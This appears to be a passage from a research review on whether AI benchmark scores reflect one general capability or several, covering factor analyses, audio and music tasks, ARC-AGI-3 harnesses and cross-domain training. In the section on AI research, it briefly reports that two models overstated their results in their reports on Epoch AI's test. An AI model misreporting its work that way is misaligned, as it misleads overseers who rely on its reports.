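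A standard factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. Model size explained about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for model size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities. No factor dominated in the proposed model, where the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

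However, the new model differs from the standard one both by including model size and by transforming the scores to allow for the S-shaped relationship between capability and test results. When Kearns applied only the transformation, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as before. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and the result is not evidence that the factor was really model size. The finding is still useful because it shows that a general factor can look stronger or weaker depending on how researchers scale the scores.

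The general factor could closely follow model size and still be real. Kearns reasonably treats size as a design choice rather than a capability, but the scale claim is that larger models have more of some general capability. If so, the factor should correlate strongly with size. The average correlation of 0.48 that remained after the adjustment is harder to explain by size alone, although differences in training data and methods could produce it.

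Kearns also tested whether the new model could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. On 12 of the 19 tasks, its error was smaller than that of a method based on principal components, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). On this evidence, the model with several capabilities is easier to interpret but not clearly better at prediction.

Kearns's parallel analysis supported five factors, whereas Krakauer's supported only one. Sample size probably explains part of the difference. Krakauer's analysis covered 19 models, and random scores for so few can easily produce a fairly large second component, so a real one has to be even larger to be detected. Kearns's covered 4,395, which is enough to detect even a small factor. Krakauer's result is therefore weak evidence against a second factor, and Kearns's fifth factor, though statistically significant,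 may be too small to matter in practice.

### Adding people to the table

All these analyses compare AI models only with one another. A single axis of capability is much harder to defend when people are included as test-takers. Most people solve nearly all abstract visual puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark, but do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern.

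This is a double dissociation between people and AI models. The ECI formula can't reproduce it, because it gives each test-taker only one capability.

A four-axis extension of the ECI, published in September 2026, deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has its own loadings, a₁ to a₄, which are how much it depends on each ability:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

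Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version that multiplies them, so that a test-taker needs every relevant ability, as in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human intelligence, but fitting that version did not produce a stable solution.

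The four axes correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks such as software projects, and older question-answering tests. By the summer of 2026, the best models scored higher than every group of people on the science axis, including committees of experts. On the puzzle axis, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The fourth axis is of little use for assessing current models, because no one had run the leading ones on the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly.

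The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a single axis did, by about 1,000 points on a measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. But the comparison included both people and the puzzles that people find easy, a combination that a single axis cannot fit. It therefore does not measure how much four axes improve predictions for AI models alone.

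The number and meaning of the axes are also less certain than that margin suggests. The table was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and many different sets of axes could explain those scores equally well. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that more expert groups of people were at least as good as less expert groups on every axis, and that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. Repeated runs produced different axes until these assumptions were added. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, though four of them placed the human groups differently, mainly on practical tasks. The case for these particular four axes therefore depends on the assumptions, but the case for more than one axis doesn't, since it follows directly from the reversal between puzzles and science questions.

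## Skills on which AI systems depart from their overall score

An AI model's general score can predict most of its benchmark results but be far off for a particular skill. Researchers have measured several such gaps, a few of which closed within months.

### Finding the beat in a recording

The closest AI equivalent of the cockatoo's ability is beat tracking, in which a program takes a music recording and lists the times of its beats. The task doesn't test movement, and it doesn't always test prediction, since a program that analyses 30 seconds of music at once can use the music after a beat as well as the music before it.

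Researchers score beat trackers with the F-measure. It combines precision, the share of the program's beats that are right, with recall, the share of the real beats that it finds:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A beat marked by a program usually counts as correct if it falls within 70 milliseconds of one marked by a person. At 120 bpm that allows a phase error of up to 50° either way, which is lenient. A program that marks every beat and also every midpoint between beats has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F-score is 67%.

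Programs built only for beat tracking are tiny. *Beat this! Accurate beat tracking without DBN postprocessing* (Foscarin, Schlüter and Widmer, 2024) describes one with about 20 million parameters. It scored 89.1% on GTZAN, a standard test collection that it was not trained on, and a version with 2 million parameters scored 88.8%. The best scores had barely risen two years later, when the tracker in *Masked diffusion enables coherent beat tracking* (2026) reached 89.7% and tied overall with a system ten times its size. *CASM* (2026) lists a leading system at only 61.7% on a set of more difficult recordings.

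People don't fully agree about beats either. In *GlobalTap*, Botticelli-Wells, Anglada-Tort and colleagues (2026) had 746 people in ten countries tap along to popular songs from 59 countries, then combined the taps for each song into one list of beats. Lists from two separate groups of 50 people agreed at 91.8%. An older tracker called madmom came close to that, agreeing with the tappers at 89.7%, while Beat This! agreed with them at 84.1%. Madmom has only 0.73 million parameters (Fang, Wang and Fujinaga, 2026, *Can Music Generation Models Tap Along?*).

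Large general models have done much worse. *CMI-Bench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in words, ranging from 0.3 to 13 billion parameters. The best at this task, Qwen-Audio (8.4 billion parameters), scored 23.7% on GTZAN, compared with 88.3% for a specialist. On ballroom dance music, the scores were 22.0% and 96.8%. Eight of the 11 models scored below 4% on GTZAN.

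This comparison is unfair to the general models, because Ma and colleagues accepted only beats within 20 milliseconds. If scores rose in proportion to the wider window, Qwen-Audio would reach 83%, but the other ten models would still score about 40% or less. Qwen-Audio probably wouldn't reach 83%, since the models sometimes copied the example times from the instructions.

### General models and specialists on the same yardstick

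Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO*, scored both kinds of system in the same way. One task was to name the tempo of synthesised music, which is easier than finding every beat, just as tempo matching is easier for animals than phase alignment. Other tasks were to transcribe meetings with several speakers and to identify which sounds occur in a recording and when. Each task had a different specialist program.

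| System | Tempo right to within 4% | Word errors in meetings | Sound events located (F-measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.3% | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 18.0% | 209.7% | 3.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 after extra training | 46.9% | 43.5% | 59.3% |
| Specialists | 45.0% | 31.4% | 35.0% |

(Word errors can exceed 100% because invented words count.)

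On tempo, the specialist madmom did slightly better than Qwen3-Omni, which has about 30 billion parameters, roughly 40,000 times as many as madmom. In transcription, a speech recogniser with 0.6 billion parameters made a third fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But two of the general models were better than the specialist at locating sounds, even before any extra training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni are both general models, yet Gemini made far fewer transcription errors and Qwen was far better at tempo. This double dissociation remains even if one-purpose programs are excluded from a scale of general capability, as a defender of the single-axis view could reasonably propose, just as a pocket calculator is excluded from a scale of human intelligence. Formatting errors don't explain the general models' poor results, because large gaps remained when Kulkarni and colleagues scored only the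 answers that their software could read.

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and nobody seems to have published results on these tests for the leading models of late 2026. The scores show that general models can have large gaps in their hearing, but the newest models may no longer have them.

### What extra training changes

Ma and colleagues suggest that general models do badly at such tasks partly because their training included few recordings with time-stamped labels. This is supported by Audio Flamingo 3, whose tempo score rose from 18.0% to 46.9% after Kulkarni and colleagues trained it on time-stamped speech, sounds and music.

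However, the trained model seems to have learned mainly about synthesised music, the only kind in its training data. On recordings of real pianos, it named the tempo correctly only 24.8% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the original model. Pianists vary their tempo more than synthesisers do, which may partly explain the low score.

Fang and colleagues tried a different approach with MusicGen, a model that generates music. They left MusicGen unchanged and trained a 10.4-million-parameter module that connects two copies of it. The first copy processes a song, and the second generates a percussion track to go with it. A small program then reads the beats from the percussion. This system scored about 85% on GTZAN. The small program scored only 37% when it read the songs directly, so MusicGen and the module accounted for most of the system's score.

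Much of the ability to find the beat in a song seems to have come from the new training, which used 49 hours of music. When the researchers replaced the copy that processes the song with an untrained network and trained that too, the score fell by just 6 percentage points. It is therefore only partly right that MusicGen already contained the beat and just needed a way to express it, much as an animal might sense a beat but lack the connection to move with it.

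### Stronger models that do worse

If capability were one-dimensional, a stronger model should do at least as well as a weaker one on every task. In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse, and identified 11. In one, a model read about a bet and its outcome, then had to say whether the bet had been wise given the odds. Larger models more often judged the bet by its outcome rather than the odds.

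Most of these reversals didn't last. Jason Wei and colleagues soon tested models trained with five times as much computing power, and only four of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline. On six of the others, performance fell with size and then rose again. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on the betting task.

*MusTBench* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when an instrument enters or leaves a song, in what order changes happen, and when the music is most intense. Average scores ran in nearly the opposite order to the models' general strength: 41.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 40.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 36.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. Kwon and colleagues conclude that locating events in time is a specialised capability and not a by-product of better reasoning.

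The decline was narrower than those averages suggest. All four models were about equally good at identifying when a sound enters, with 55–60% of answers within three seconds. The two Gemini 3 models were better than the older ones at finding the most intense passages. They declined most at identifying when a sound leaves, where Gemini 3 Pro was right 44.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.5%.

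Training again made a large difference. Kwon and colleagues used it to raise the average score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 18.2 to 43.7, above all four Gemini models.

### The same music as text, image and sound

Some gaps depend on the form in which a model receives a question. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about chorales, such as the pitch of the fourth soprano note. It asked each question with the music as text notation, as an image of the score and as a recording. The right answer was the same each time, but models were most accurate with text, less accurate with images and least accurate with recordings. Across all three formats, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.0% right and the seven other models got between 39.3% and 46.3%. Random guessing would give 20%, though models scored somewhat above that even without the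 music.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) found a similar gap in three models, which were nearly perfect when the music came as MIDI, a digital list of notes, but did worse with audio.

The models can therefore answer many of these questions once something else has turned the music into symbols. The remaining gap is more than a matter of format, because turning sights or sounds into symbols is itself a skill. A person who can analyse a printed score but can't identify notes by ear has a real gap in ability. The models' gap lies more in perception than in knowledge of music.

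### Puzzle games

Abstract puzzles are the best case for studying how long these gaps last. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all the games, but leading AI models scored under 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

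The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
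| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July, public games only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November figures come from two posts that month by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

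OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters. After each action, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of dropping it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

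According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised approach so that comparisons between companies are fair. But the standard harness also makes the results sensitive to other settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across levels of reasoning effort, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, while the model's official score is 30.2%. These two figures aren't directly comparable if Strands used the public games, but the difference is still very large.

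The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. The standard harness also tests how well a model chooses what to write down. That is a useful skill, but a low score doesn't show that a model can't solve the puzzles.

The harness explains only part of the gap between models and people. There was also a real difference in ability, which disappeared within months. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, even with the adapted harness. About two months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

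In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the version before ARC-AGI-3, according to François Chollet and colleagues. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Yet the same model scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 that month, so success on one set of abstract puzzles was a poor predictor of success on the next.

### Inventing a training method

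In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved several theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. They did much worse at AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

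Unreleased models found many of the autumn's proofs, so these results come from different systems. The models that found the proofs might also have done better on Epoch's test. GPT-5.6 Sol allows a more direct comparison. According to OpenAI, it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem about networks. In the same period it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can play and 15% on Epoch's test, far lower than its mathematics would suggest.

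One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof quickly and with little compute, while testing an idea about training takes long experiments with noisy results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes easily verified tasks from open-ended ones. In that project, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample.

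Epoch's standard is also demanding, because the human method was already known to work, while many human attempts at new training methods achieve nothing. A comparison of models with researchers should ideally measure how far a typical researcher would get with the same budget. AI research also involves many skills. Epoch AI has divided it into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

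### Sorting the causes

The best way to find the cause of a gap is to change one thing and see whether the gap narrows. By that standard, the evidence about the cause is good for some of these cases and weak for others.

| Skill | What narrowed the gap | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a tempo, locating events in music | Training on time-stamped examples | Missing training data |
| Answering questions about a piece of music | Replacing sound or images with text | Input format, and weak perception |
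| Puzzle games, mid-2026 | Keeping the model's reasoning between moves | Test setup, and a real difference at the time |
| Puzzle games, late 2026 | Newer models | The real difference had largely gone |
| Inventing a training method | Newer models, but only partly | Probably a real difference |

Finding beats probably belongs with naming a tempo, although no one has published a general audio-language model's beat-tracking score before and after such training.

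How strongly a gap counts against a single axis of general capability depends on its cause. A gap caused by the test setup is mostly measurement error. A gap caused by missing training data is easier to fix than other gaps, but until someone fixes it, the model really can't do the task and its overall score is misleading.

Researchers also look for tasks that models fail, which creates a strong selection effect. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes being hard for AI and easy for humans as an important characteristic of ARC-AGI tasks, and ARC Prize says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between the two. A benchmark built this way will start with a large gap regardless of how ability is structured overall.

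Suppose a model's scores on 1,000 tasks were normally distributed around its general level, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst score would typically be about 32 points below that level, and a paper about that one task would make the model look very uneven. Some of the shortfall might be bad luck that a second test would remove, and developers would probably start working on the task once they heard about it. Published gaps may therefore close faster than the ones nobody has noticed. To learn how often a general score is badly wrong about performance on a task, researchers would have to choose tasks without first checking how well models do on them.

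## Why AI skills rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that could explain this. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve a model only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and they rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of them.

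The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at one language task after another. Burnham takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, since that spending would make little sense if a single ability drove everything. But Burnham acknowledges that this training could also help with other tasks.

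If AI skills rise together only because someone pays to improve each one, then skills that nobody pays to improve will fall behind as AI progresses.

### One table of scores, two possible causes

AI test scores can correlate strongly without any general ability if developers improve unrelated skills at the same pace. Suppose each score is the sum of a trend that raises all scores equally over time and a skill specific to that test, and that these skills are independent. If the trend has a variance of 4 across models and each skill has a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. With five tests, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the first principal component explains 84% of the variance. Among models released on the same date, the correlations are zero, and in a large sample the first component explains about 20%.

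A single ability with a variance of 4 would also produce correlations of 0.8 and a share of 84%. But models released on the same date would still differ in that ability. If its variance among them is 1, the tests correlate at 0.5:

| World | Correlation, all models | First component, all models | Correlation, one date | First component, one date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 0.8 | 84% | 0 | 20% |
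| Deep | 0.8 | 84% | 0.5 | 60% |

Comparing models of the same age therefore helps to tell the two worlds apart, but it isn't enough. Krakauer found that benchmarks still correlated strongly after removing the time trend, which is evidence against the simplest contingent world but not against one in which some developers have more money, chips and data than others. A rich developer can pay to improve every skill, so differences in budget could reproduce the bottom row of the table exactly. As with Thomson's model of human test scores, we can't tell from the correlations alone what causes them.

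Experiments are more informative. If researchers train a model on one subject, its performance should improve on every subject in a deep world, but only on that subject in a contingent world.

### Training on one subject

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems alone, using two methods. In imitation (supervised fine-tuning), the model learned to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

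| What the benchmark tests | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

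Reinforcement learning on maths raised every score in the table, though instruction-following barely improved. Imitation improved the model's maths almost as much but made it worse at programming, common sense and following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar contrast between the two methods in more than 20 existing models. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found that training on one kind of maths problem helped with other maths benchmarks after the reinforcement stage but not after the imitation stage.

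Imitation raised the maths score by 39 points but lowered the instruction-following score by 27, which is inconsistent with a purely deep world. However, some of the changes may reflect how the model answers rather than what it can do. The original model had little practice at answering questions in a set format, which could explain why its planning score jumped from 10.7% to over 65% with either method. Imitation may have had the opposite effect on a test of spotting made-up information, where the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A score that close to zero suggests the model was no longer giving answers the scoring software could use.

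To limit this problem, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) continued each training run until accuracy levelled off. Each run used reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects: maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). Maths, programming and science improved readily with training on other subjects, while logic, tables and simulation improved mainly with training on the subject itself. The hardest tasks, such as ARC-AGI puzzles, gained almost nothing from training on other subjects.

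Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already read a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what they knew, while less familiar subjects required new learning. If that is right, gains in maths from training on other subjects are poor evidence of a single growing ability. The training may just have helped the models use several skills they already had.

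The choice of problems mattered too. Training on harder maths instead of a mixture raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the HumanEval programming score from 82.3% to 73.1%. But training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. Developers in a contingent world could therefore add skills without sacrificing existing ones, and benchmark scores would rise together.

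Cheng and colleagues also compared existing models built from the same starting point. Three models trained mainly on maths or science scored at most 1% on logic-grid puzzles, while a model trained on all six subjects scored 39%. This gap is less impressive than it looks. The test gives partial credit, so even random guesses should score something, and the three models probably did so badly partly because they gave their answers in the wrong format.

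Newer experiments vary the reward as well as the subject. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts. These were either maths problems, with a reward for right answers, or ordinary chat requests, with a reward from a model trained on human preferences. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's replies to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

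| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Maths, rewarded for right answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Chat, rewarded for preferred replies | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Chat training improved maths and programming about as much as maths training did, as one might expect in a deep world. But although the two trained models were almost identical at maths and programming, one was twice as good as the other at conversation. Training on only 1,000 prompts also produced most of the maths and programming gains, which again suggests that training was bringing out existing skills. Yin and colleagues checked the maths answers and found that the model was making fewer reasoning errors, not just formatting its answers better. They didn't do this check for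 programming, where the gain was larger.

These results don't always agree with earlier ones. Maths training left the smaller model's science score unchanged, whereas Huan and colleagues' model gained 15 points. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on maths raised them by 5.0. Maths was among the subjects that helped the others least. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that simulation needed its own training, so transfer seems to depend on the model as well as the subjects.

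All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family, and changed only the last stage of training, so the results may not apply to the leading models. In the models tested, training on one subject often helps with others, so the skills are not entirely separate. But which subjects it helps, and by how much, varies too widely for a single ability to explain the results.

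### Components inside the network

Researchers can also look for a common cause by testing whether different tasks depend on the same parts of a network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and identified the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Disabling the top 1% of these units badly impaired language in all ten models tested. The models had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but afterwards, in five examples, they produced gibberish or the wrong ending. Disabling the same number of random units had little effect.

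The method was less successful for other abilities. Units identified using arithmetic problems were especially important for difficult maths in only three of ten models, and units identified using stories about false beliefs were important for social reasoning in four. Each of these two searches used one benchmark, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters.

People with brain damage confined to the language areas lose much of their language but largely keep their arithmetic, reasoning and understanding of what others believe. The damaged models couldn't show this separation because they received every question as text. A model that can't understand the question will fail even if its reasoning is intact, so its failure doesn't show that language and reasoning are one ability.

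Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using pairs of almost identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance as:

importance = (activation on first question − activation on second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

They applied this to 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then disrupted the neurons important for one task and measured the loss of accuracy on others:

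| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

When Han and colleagues disrupted language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but could still reason. Disrupting physical reasoning neurons made the models reach wrong conclusions, though their sentences were still well formed. This double dissociation within a single network resembles the human evidence much more closely. It is also better controlled than evidence from brain injuries usually is, because researchers can choose exactly which neurons to disrupt and test the same network on every task. The older GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but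 no clear division between kinds of reasoning, so the division in the newer models is unlikely to come only from differences in the tasks' wording.

These results favour separate abilities, but the method could easily miss a general one. A neuron that responds equally to both questions in a pair gets an importance of zero, even if the model couldn't answer either question without it. Neurons that help with reading the text or keeping track of information could serve every task and never appear in the results. Han and colleagues also left out the network's attention components, which move information between words. The 3.0% overlap between domains is small, but it is at least 30 times what two random sets of that size would share.

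Across models, scores in different domains would rise together even if no neuron served two domains. A bigger network has more room for all its components, and more training data can improve all of them.

### Smooth progress from separate skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory in which separate skills produce smooth overall progress. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), falls steadily as models grow. The theory assumes that prediction draws on many skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the *k*th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

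If lacking a skill costs the same on every prediction that needs it, the avoidable loss after learning *n* skills depends on how often the model needs the ones it still lacks:

avoidable loss ∝ Σₖ₎ₙ k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

With α = 1, a model that has learned 10 skills still has 5.8% of the original avoidable loss, and one that has learned 100 has 0.6%. Learning an eleventh skill lowers the remaining loss only from 5.8% to 5.3%, which would hardly show on a graph of overall progress. But on a benchmark that depends entirely on that skill, the model would suddenly go from failing to succeeding.

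If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size and the loss falls as a power of size. For the language models that Michaud and colleagues studied, α was about 0.083, so a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its avoidable loss.

In this theory, the skills have nothing in common, but a single number, *n*, determines which ones a model has because every model learns them in the same order. Benchmarks would therefore correlate with one another and with scale even if no general ability existed. This holds only if developers train on similar mixtures of data. If a developer adds a lot of code, the model learns programming skills earlier in the order, and *n* alone is no longer enough to describe it.

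To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly in order from most common to rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. The dataset was designed to suit the theory, so this shows only that the mechanism can work. In real language models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at a particular model size, but most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

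In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high, fell over a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. The fall came at about the same point in repeated runs, which suggests that the data largely determined the order of learning. Models learned common tokens early, and learned code and tokens that depended on distant context late. Adding up the separate falls reproduced the smooth overall loss curve. When the researchers gave more weight to text that a model was about to learn, the model's loss fell 11% faster.

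This is good evidence that a smooth average can hide uneven learning, but weaker evidence for discrete skills. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which reduces its history to one main step, and a token isn't a skill. Other papers cast doubt on how separate the steps are. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks like the one Michaud and colleagues assumed, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks slowly built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps.

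A more important objection is that skills may depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating them as independent, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Shared prerequisites would be a middle ground between Burnham's two worlds. Improving one prerequisite would improve every skill built on it and no others, which could explain why training on one subject helps some subjects much more than others. For instance, reading tables and working out what a program does might both require keeping track of many values at once. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that training on tables helped with simulation far more than training on maths did, but nobody has yet shown that this is the reason.

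## How well a single score predicts performance on new tasks

A general score could be useful even if it doesn't reflect a single ability, as long as it predicts how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. The prediction's accuracy depends on how new the task is. If other models have been tested on a benchmark, researchers know its difficulty and slope, and the ECI formula can turn a model's overall score into a predicted result. If no model has been tested on it, the formula can't predict a specific result, and researchers can only expect higher-ranked models to do better. That expectation can mislead, as when Claude Opus 5 scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but 30% on ARC-AGI-3.

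### Predicting missing benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested its formula by cross-validation, dividing 1,324 scores into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 27 from guessing the overall average every time. The paper's statistics imply an error of only about 7 points on the scores used to fit the formula, so a close fit to known scores exaggerates how well the formula predicts unknown ones.

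Predictions that are off by ten points are useful but not precise. For a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a model scoring near 50%, ten points equals about three months of progress by the leading models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used newer data covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. When they hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the remaining scores, the median error was 4.6 points. This isn't directly comparable with the 10 points above, because a median gives no extra weight to the largest errors.

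Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one. The first was general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depended on it in the same direction. The second separated benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition maths and web search. Adding more factors made the predictions worse, but AI models may still have more than two abilities, because extra factors can easily fit noise when so much of the table is empty.

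Forecasting a newly released model is harder because the existing table has no scores for it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of its errors are zero by definition, so the typical error on the other 20 must be larger than the reported median.

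The predictions ranked models fairly reliably. On a typical benchmark, they ordered 84% of model pairs correctly, and 92% of pairs whose real scores differed by at least five points.

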